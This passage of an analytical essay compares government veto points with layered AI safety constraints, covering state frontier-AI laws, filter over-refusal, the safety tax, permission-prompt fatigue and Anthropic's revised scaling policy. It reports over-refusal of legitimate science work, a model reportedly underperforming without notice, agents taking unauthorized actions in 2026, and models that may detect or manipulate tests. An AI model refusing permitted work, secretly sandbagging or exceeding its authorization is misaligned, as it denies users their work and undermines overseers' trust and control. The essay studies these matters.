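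Much of a developer's compliance cost is fixed. If the three states' rules required ten employees at $300,000 each and a $2 million audit, compliance would cost $5 million a year. That would be about 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. Large developers therefore have less to lose from such laws than their smaller rivals. Anthropic, a large developer, supported the Illinois bill, perhaps out of concern for safety, for competitive advantage, or both.

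Some of the costs are hidden in the way Teles describes. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws, so taxpayers won't see much of it in the state budget. Lawyers and auditors also gain from complexity, so law firms' warnings deserve some care. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers, among other steps, to start looking for an auditor before 2028, and Levi and colleagues suggest considering a trial audit.

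### Washington's attempts to override the states

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The bill needed only a simple majority, so the filibuster didn't defeat the moratorium. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators had little reason to defend the moratorium once it was sure to lose. Still, Congress chose on this occasion to let the states continue.

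President Trump then tried to do much the same without a statute. His executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

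In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Fiefia. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The president has no formal role in making Utah's laws, so the letter was at most a veto in practice. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and plans to bring the bill back.

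Colorado retreated more visibly. Its 2024 AI Act regulated the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it.

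The Federal Trade Commission made another attempt in July, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a freeze of three years, which Fiefia later called "a lifetime in AI".

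Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but states could still protect minors, set conditions for their own purchases and regulate businesses that use AI.

In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which needed no vote. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord doesn't displace any state law, so a company that signed it and also falls under the Illinois act has one more set of commitments to follow.

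### How well does Teles's theory fit?

Teles's idea that legislators layer new policies on top of old ones fits the frontier laws only partly. All three laws leave a developer's other legal duties in place, and each state has its own agency. But New York replaced the first version of its law, Colorado replaced its earlier law, and California and Illinois prevented another layer of rules by barring their cities from regulating frontier models separately.

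The states regulate developers indirectly, by requiring them to describe their own safety standards and follow them. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. This approach may be sensible while nobody knows which technical standards would work. The federal efforts are harder to defend on those grounds, because broadband money has little to do with the safety of a frontier model.

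Governors did use their veto power to get changes to AI bills. Newsom vetoed a more ambitious California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its author returned with the much narrower SB 53. In New York, Hochul's negotiators got California's wording into the state's law. These bargains made one law narrower and the other more like California's, whereas Teles expects such bargains to make laws more complicated. A governor may make a law simpler when they mainly want it to be lighter or more uniform, rather than to protect an existing program.

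The FRONTIER Act is closer to Teles's pattern. Its supporters want one rulebook, but each exception keeps some state rules in place. On November 19, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

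Under a federal floor, the company would have to follow the federal law and every stricter state law, and someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. If a state required a brief report within 72 hours and Congress required a detailed one within a week, either could claim to protect the public better, and the dispute might end up in court. Butler argues that a strong enough federal law would avoid much of this by matching the best state protections, and that courts would resolve any direct conflicts as they usually do.

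Neither version will pass easily. A floor would probably need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and it would need the signature of Trump, who has asked for lighter rules. A bill that overrode stronger state laws would need Democratic votes in both chambers. Committees are also protecting their jurisdiction, as they did in Teles's account of the health care law. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI. Fiefia and Butler doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, though Schruers expected some movement.

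Disagreement in Washington blocks a federal law, but states can still change policy one at a time. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so further laws are likely. The complexity they add will depend largely on whether those states copy the text of existing laws.

The existing state laws also allow federal rules to replace them in part. California and New York may let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois goes further and would accept an equivalent federal law in place of its own requirements, but only if that law also requires independent audits. Complying with European law doesn't satisfy any of the three states' laws, although the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, proposed to accept it. If Congress set minimum standards without requiring audits,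 a company would still have to hire an auditor for Illinois.

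## Do stacked safety constraints make AI systems less competent?

Developers also constrain the AI systems themselves, and these constraints apply to every request instead of once a quarter. A deployed model usually has several layers of constraints, and each layer can fail in two ways.

| Layer | What it does | Wrongful stop | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | the model has learned to decline certain requests | declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one | answers a harmful request that looks innocent |
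| Input and output filters | separate programs scan what goes in and what comes out | block technical text that they misread | let harmful text through |
| Permission prompt | the system asks the user before it acts, for example before deleting a file | interrupts work the user wanted done | the user approves out of habit |
| Human approval | a specialist or manager signs off on the action | delays or rejects a sound plan | the reviewer lacks the time to look closely |

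Over-refusal is when an AI system refuses a harmless request. Engineers who build filters call blocking something harmless a false positive and missing something harmful a false negative.

On two recent models in Anthropic's Claude family, filters check every request and everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A biologist who uploads an old paper can therefore set off a filter with a sentence someone else wrote. The system then blocks the request or passes it to an older model, depending on the subject.

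### How small errors add up

If n filters each wrongly block a share p of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten filters that each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests would together block about 9.6 percent.

The same formula applies to an AI agent, which carries out a long task in many steps. If a filter wrongly stops 1 percent of steps, it will interrupt 39 percent of 50-step tasks. The two lower rates in the table are the ones Anthropic reported for the 2025 and 2026 versions of its main filter system, applied here to each step of a task.

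| Wrongful stops per step | 10-step tasks interrupted | 50-step tasks interrupted | 500-step tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.38% | 3.7% | 17% | 85% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |

Real filters tend to flag the same requests because developers train them on similar examples. If all ten filters flagged the same 1 percent of requests, the stack would block only that 1 percent. If half of each filter's mistakes fell on requests that all ten flag and the other half were independent, the stack would block 5.4 percent.

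Wrongful stops also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose 2 percent of tasks involve a sensitive subject such as toxins, and a filter wrongly stops half the steps in those tasks and none in the rest. The average is still 1 percent of steps, but the filter interrupts only 2 percent of 50-step tasks, instead of the 39 percent it would interrupt if the stops fell at random. People who work on toxins can hardly finish anything, so a system with a low average rate of wrongful stops can still be nearly useless to a few professions.

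The damage from a safety check also depends on whether it ends the task or only pauses it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, point out that one refusal ends the whole run in an automated protein-design process, where each program passes its output to the next. A permission prompt only pauses the work, but 50 two-minute pauses add 100 minutes to a task.

### What filters cost

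Anthropic's main filters are called constitutional classifiers. A classifier is an AI model, usually a small one, that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company writes a list of principles about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It then has Claude generate many examples of harmful and harmless text and trains the classifiers on them. They are mainly meant to stop the model from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

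An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical. The two later versions needed much less computing, according to the figures in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the filters | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |

The company reports that the 2026 version also protected better in its tests, so the improvement did not come from lowering the standard.

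These numbers are less exact than they look. The 0.38 percent represents about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Anthropic tested the 2025 version on a mid-sized model but calculated the 1 percent for a larger one, Claude Opus 4. The same filter uses a smaller share of the computing when the model it guards is bigger, which may explain part of the fall. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* describes a 40-fold reduction in computing over the previous classifiers. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures that reduction against an intermediate design that used about 50 percent more computing than the older system.

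Most of the improvement came from changing how the checks were combined. In the 2025 version, a classifier blocked any request it flagged. In the 2026 version, a first check screens every exchange and sends the ones it flags to a more accurate second check. The first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra compute. It flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges, according to United Nations University. Since only 0.05 percent of all exchanges end in a refusal, the second check clears about 99 of every 100 flagged exchanges.

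The second check therefore works as an appeal instead of another veto. As in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, a request goes through if either check accepts it. This design blocks fewer harmless requests but lets a harmful one through if either check misses it, so the first check has to err toward flagging.

Monitoring what agents do may take more computing than screening conversations. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misaligned behavior. OpenAI says this takes significant computing.

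Filters also make more mistakes on harder material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26 percent of those from GPQA, a set written at PhD level. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. So the errors probably came from classifiers too weak to interpret the chemistry correctly, and better ones should make fewer.

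### Who gets refused?

In most subjects, over-refusal is now rare. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent, or about two questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent overall but 2 percent in Zulu. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that the model refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic says the later Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

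Protein design is an exception. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests and sent each request to 19 models five times. The requests in each set described the same task but used different proteins, one from a human, one from a dangerous germ, and one from either a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled germs. They also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any model should refuse.

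| Model | Human proteins | Toxins and tightly controlled germs | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1% |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, but refusals of the riskiest ones were already at 100 percent, so the extra caution gained nothing on this test. Grok and Gemini refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones, which shows that a model can be safe without heavy over-refusal. Mistral also refused few harmless requests, but only because it hardly refuses anything. The middle column is harder to judge, because those requests described legitimate research and people can reasonably disagree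 about how many a model should refuse.

Almost all of the Claude refusals gave the same reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter was applying a few standard responses. They caution that they measured each company's whole service rather than the model alone.

*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar contrast between two newer Claude models asked to screen biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of toxins and 38 percent of harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of toxins, a difference within the margin of error, but only 7 percent of harmless sequences.

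Before anyone measured the problem, Weidener's team, which works at a company that applies AI to science, had seen one provider refuse routine requests that another answered the same week. Complaints grew louder in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with an intentionally broad biology filter. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that starting with a broad filter let the company release the model while it continued to refine the filter. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says the safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions, a figure that includes correct stops.

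Security researchers and ordinary programmers face similar interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new security filter flags harmless coding and debugging more often. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and said the filters would still block some harmless uses. Those filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

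Safety constraints can hinder even work meant to reduce harm. *GMP* (2026) asked models to sort online posts by the rules they broke, which requires reading offensive text. OpenAI's small open model, GPT-oss 20B, failed to respond to more than 90 percent of the posts, usually returning nothing.

### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated work, an effect known as the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop.

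Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the drop in three open models already trained to reason step by step. They trained each model further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One version of the data used short refusals, all preceded by the same brief reasoning, and the other, SafeChain, used long reasoning. The table gives GPQA scores and, in parentheses, the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

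| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 59 (60.4%) | 35 (0.8%) | 52 (30.8%) |
| DeepSeek-32B | 56 (50.7%) | 40 (6.3%) | 55 (42.1%) |
| LIMO-32B | 49 (29.5%) | 35 (1.2%) | 41 (30.5%) |

The average score of s1.1-32B on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 after training on short refusals, and to 56.3 after training on SafeChain. The score of 32.5 is below the 40.8 that the underlying model had scored before it learned to reason at length. The short refusals may have taught the models to stop thinking early.

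Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning trade off against each other, but their figures don't show a fixed ratio between reasoning lost and safety gained. LIMO-32B lost eight points on reasoning after training on SafeChain and became no safer. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point, though it also gained little safety. They suspect that SafeChain disturbed DeepSeek-32B less because another DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled what it already produced.

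The experiment is also harsher than normal practice. The short-refusal training took about ten minutes and included no ordinary problems to maintain the models' other skills. The SafeChain paper had reported gains in reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm them.

Later work has tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method, which leaves the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning unchanged during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods help but a slight loss remains. For the largest commercial models, the size of the loss is unknown because outsiders rarely see scores from before safety training.

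### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. It changed this approach in August 2025 with GPT-5, which it trained to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A question about a dangerous germ might get a general explanation without laboratory instructions.

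During training, each answer gets a reward equal to its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. For example, a bare refusal that scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness gets 0.1. Full instructions for something dangerous score 0 for safety, so they get no reward however helpful they are. A safe general explanation that scores 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness gets 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it. A refusal that offers reasons and alternatives can also score well.

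To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer than the other model when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. It was slightly more helpful on harmless requests and much more helpful on malicious ones. On 620 requests related to biological risks, it matched the other model's safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

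The helpfulness gain on malicious requests comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. But human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90 percent of the new approach's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They also found the new approach more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

The experiment shows that a better kind of safety training can make a model more useful without making it less safe. It doesn't measure the safety tax, because both models had the same amount of safety training. The method also hasn't ended over-refusal at OpenAI. The later GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless protein-design requests, though some of those refusals may have come from filters.

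### Lost ability and withheld ability

A filter blocks access to an ability that the model still has. Biologists regain that ability once Anthropic approves them to use Claude Mythos 5, which Silicon Canals describes as the unrestricted version of Fable 5. The safety tax is a loss of ability in the model itself, but a developer that saved a copy from before the safety training can reverse the loss by going back to that copy and trying again.

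Governments have no such copy, so the Federal Emergency Management Agency cannot quickly recover the experience it lost when employees left. The comparison between vetocracy and AI safety is therefore weakest for lasting damage. It is stronger for immediate disruption, because a biologist whose work stops halfway loses a day's work whether the AI lacks the ability to help or is merely blocked from using it.

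Tests can easily confuse refusal with inability. When outside evaluators ran Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, flagged questions came back as refusals, which a test may score as wrong answers. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the company's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so evaluators who didn't check it would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Results can also depend heavily on how researchers count refusals. In *BioFirewall*, models' toxin detection rate differed about tenfold depending on whether a refusal counted as a detection.

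Withholding an ability does less damage when users know it is being withheld, because they can apply for access or use another model. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 performed worse, without notice, when it detected someone developing advanced language models. Those users could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or had been restricted.

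## Do burdensome constraints on AI get bypassed?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to ask the user before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they avoid the checks than a high approval rate is, since a careful reader would also approve 97 percent of the commands if 97 percent were harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, and 62 percent of users have either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these users may work on machines where a mistake does no harm, but many have evidently decided that the check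 isn't worth the interruption.

They may be right. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a prompt takes ten seconds to read, and the user notices 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones. The user then spends about 20 hours reading prompts for each dangerous command caught.

### Approving out of habit

The 13.6 percent comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI model approves or blocks each action in the user's place.

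| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' check would have stopped only six more commands, because the testers caught only 5 percent of those that auto mode missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

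Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though hasty testers may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were not working on their own code and had little at stake, so the experiment probably understates how careful people are at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption.

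Users seem to pay attention when a question interests them. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, although some may simply want a different approach.

Constraints that require less of the user have lasted better. A sandbox limits which files an agent can change and which servers it can reach, so the agent needs permission only to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March, and it became the default on most individual and team plans in August. In early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though the second figure is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic advises against using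 auto mode in place of careful human review of critical systems.

### Drug alerts and unapproved tools

Hospitals had the same problem earlier with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of the alerts.

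Doctors are often right to override medication alerts, but they also ignore some useful ones. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts at outpatient clinics in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*. Doctors overrode 53 percent of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Reviewers approved of 92 percent of the sampled overrides for allergy warnings, but only 12 percent for warnings about patients with weak kidneys.

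Making an alert harder to override can work, but it can also do harm. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly unavoidable alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors gave up the combination after 57 percent of these alerts, compared with 14 percent in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

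Employees can also bypass a constraint by using a tool their employer hasn't approved. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting confidential information into public chatbots. The University of Melbourne ran the survey with KPMG, which sells advice on AI, so the survey isn't fully independent.

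Only about 40 percent of employees said their workplace had any policy or guidance on generative AI. Some of those who reported unapproved use must therefore have been thinking of general confidentiality rules, and others may have been guessing at what their employer would allow. The survey shows that unapproved use is common, but not that strict rules cause it. Unapproved use may be just as common where an employer has no rules and no approved tool.

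### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers can go further than users because they can rewrite the constraints they placed on themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

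Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- **Politics.** The federal government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.
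- **Requirements beyond one company's reach.** The research organization RAND had described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

Much of this was due to competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 percent, and it falls to 7.8 percent if one developer pauses. Since that pause would reduce the risk, Anthropic's argument depends on a further claim, that pausing would make the other developers more dangerous by letting the least careful set the pace and by ending the safety research of the one that paused. That is plausible but hard to verify, and Anthropic benefits if people believe it.

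In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic to pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A very burdensome constraint can thus distort the assessment that is supposed to trigger it.

The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic replaced the pledge with nonbinding public safety goals and regular risk reports that it mostly writes and judges itself. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release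 a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises that other people had relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told Habryka more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it. Both wanted Anthropic held accountable for making the promise, though Mowshowitz gave it credit for announcing the change before the promise became inconvenient.

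This was closer to a repeal than a bypass, because Anthropic removed the requirement openly and before it applied. The requirement might have stopped Anthropic's work. The company kept its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it said it had been able to build at reasonable cost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains a conditional form of the pledge. The company will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors can already make such a case. Neither condition holds in a close race with careless rivals, the situation Anthropic considers likely. In other cases, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause.

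### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond what they were authorized to do. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI later said it held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns. It also quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release.

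Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause. According to OODA Loop, the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some of those environments were still closed when it announced the pause at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

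Anthropic paused some training six months after it gave up its promise to pause. Evidently it didn't need a binding pledge to pause briefly after an incident. But the old pledge was meant to work before anything went wrong, and it had no time limit. These pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's training. The two companies also paused at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of a lead. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic made a long and costly pause, and this one hardly qualifies.

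The incidents are also evidence against the idea that AI developers are too constrained everywhere. Anthropic said its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In the incidents it reported in July, the models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. The test environment was therefore the main protection, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says a third party's environment was misconfigured. Both companies used the pauses to extend their monitoring and isolate their systems better.

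Anthropic therefore had filters strict enough to stop some biologists' routine work but much weaker constraints on some of its own tests, a difference that counting the layers would not have revealed.

### How far does the comparison with the state hold?

Mowshowitz calls the old policy an experiment in "voluntary self-government", which is close to a political comparison, but he doesn't discuss vetocracy. The comparison that follows is an inference from evidence on governments and AI, not an established finding.

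Many government constraints last because a small group profits from them and organizes to keep them. With AI safety constraints, the small group is usually the one that loses. A filter that prevents a rare disaster spreads its benefit across the whole public, while the developer loses customers every day because of it. By Mancur Olson's logic, such constraints should end up too weak rather than too strong.

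Some burdensome constraints don't get bypassed. Legal duties on developers create work for lawyers and auditors, who may defend those duties. A company may also block too much because it would take the blame for a disaster but doesn't bear the full loss when blocking wastes a biologist's day.

AI constraints are also far easier to remove. A user can turn off permission prompts in the settings. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Congress can't repeal an outdated statute that quickly, and Fukuyama's idea of decay depends on institutions resisting reform. A voluntary policy has the opposite weakness, since the company it constrains can change it when it becomes burdensome.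 Presidents who bypass Congress at least risk losing in court. State laws on frontier models are the main exception, because a developer can't repeal them.

A programmer whose request one AI model refuses can usually try another, whereas the Port of Oakland had no alternative to the Army Corps of Engineers for its dredging plan. A refusal by a single AI system therefore does less damage than a refusal by a government agency, but it also gives less protection. A constraint on every developer would protect more, but as with a government agency, users would have nowhere else to go if it was badly designed. Anthropic now favors an industry-wide way of pacing development that outsiders could verify. That would be a real veto point, and its value would depend on how quickly someone could correct its mistakes.

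The comparison between the state and AI is weakest for Fukuyama's remedy, which is to trust officials with more discretion. An experienced official has a record that others can examine, and can lose a job or go to prison for abusing power. AI models have no such record in new situations, and every copy of a model shares the same faults, so one error can appear in thousands of places at once. Models are easier to judge in one way, because a developer can run the same test on a model 1,000 times, which is impossible with an official. But Anthropic warns in its own policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

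It is also unclear who should get the discretion. The 2026 policy gives more of it to the developer, which is more like a regulated company than a public agency. Auto mode gives more to the AI system but concentrates its checks on actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own environment. This trust is more cautious than the trust Fukuyama wants for officials, and it can expand one type of action at a time as the evidence improves.
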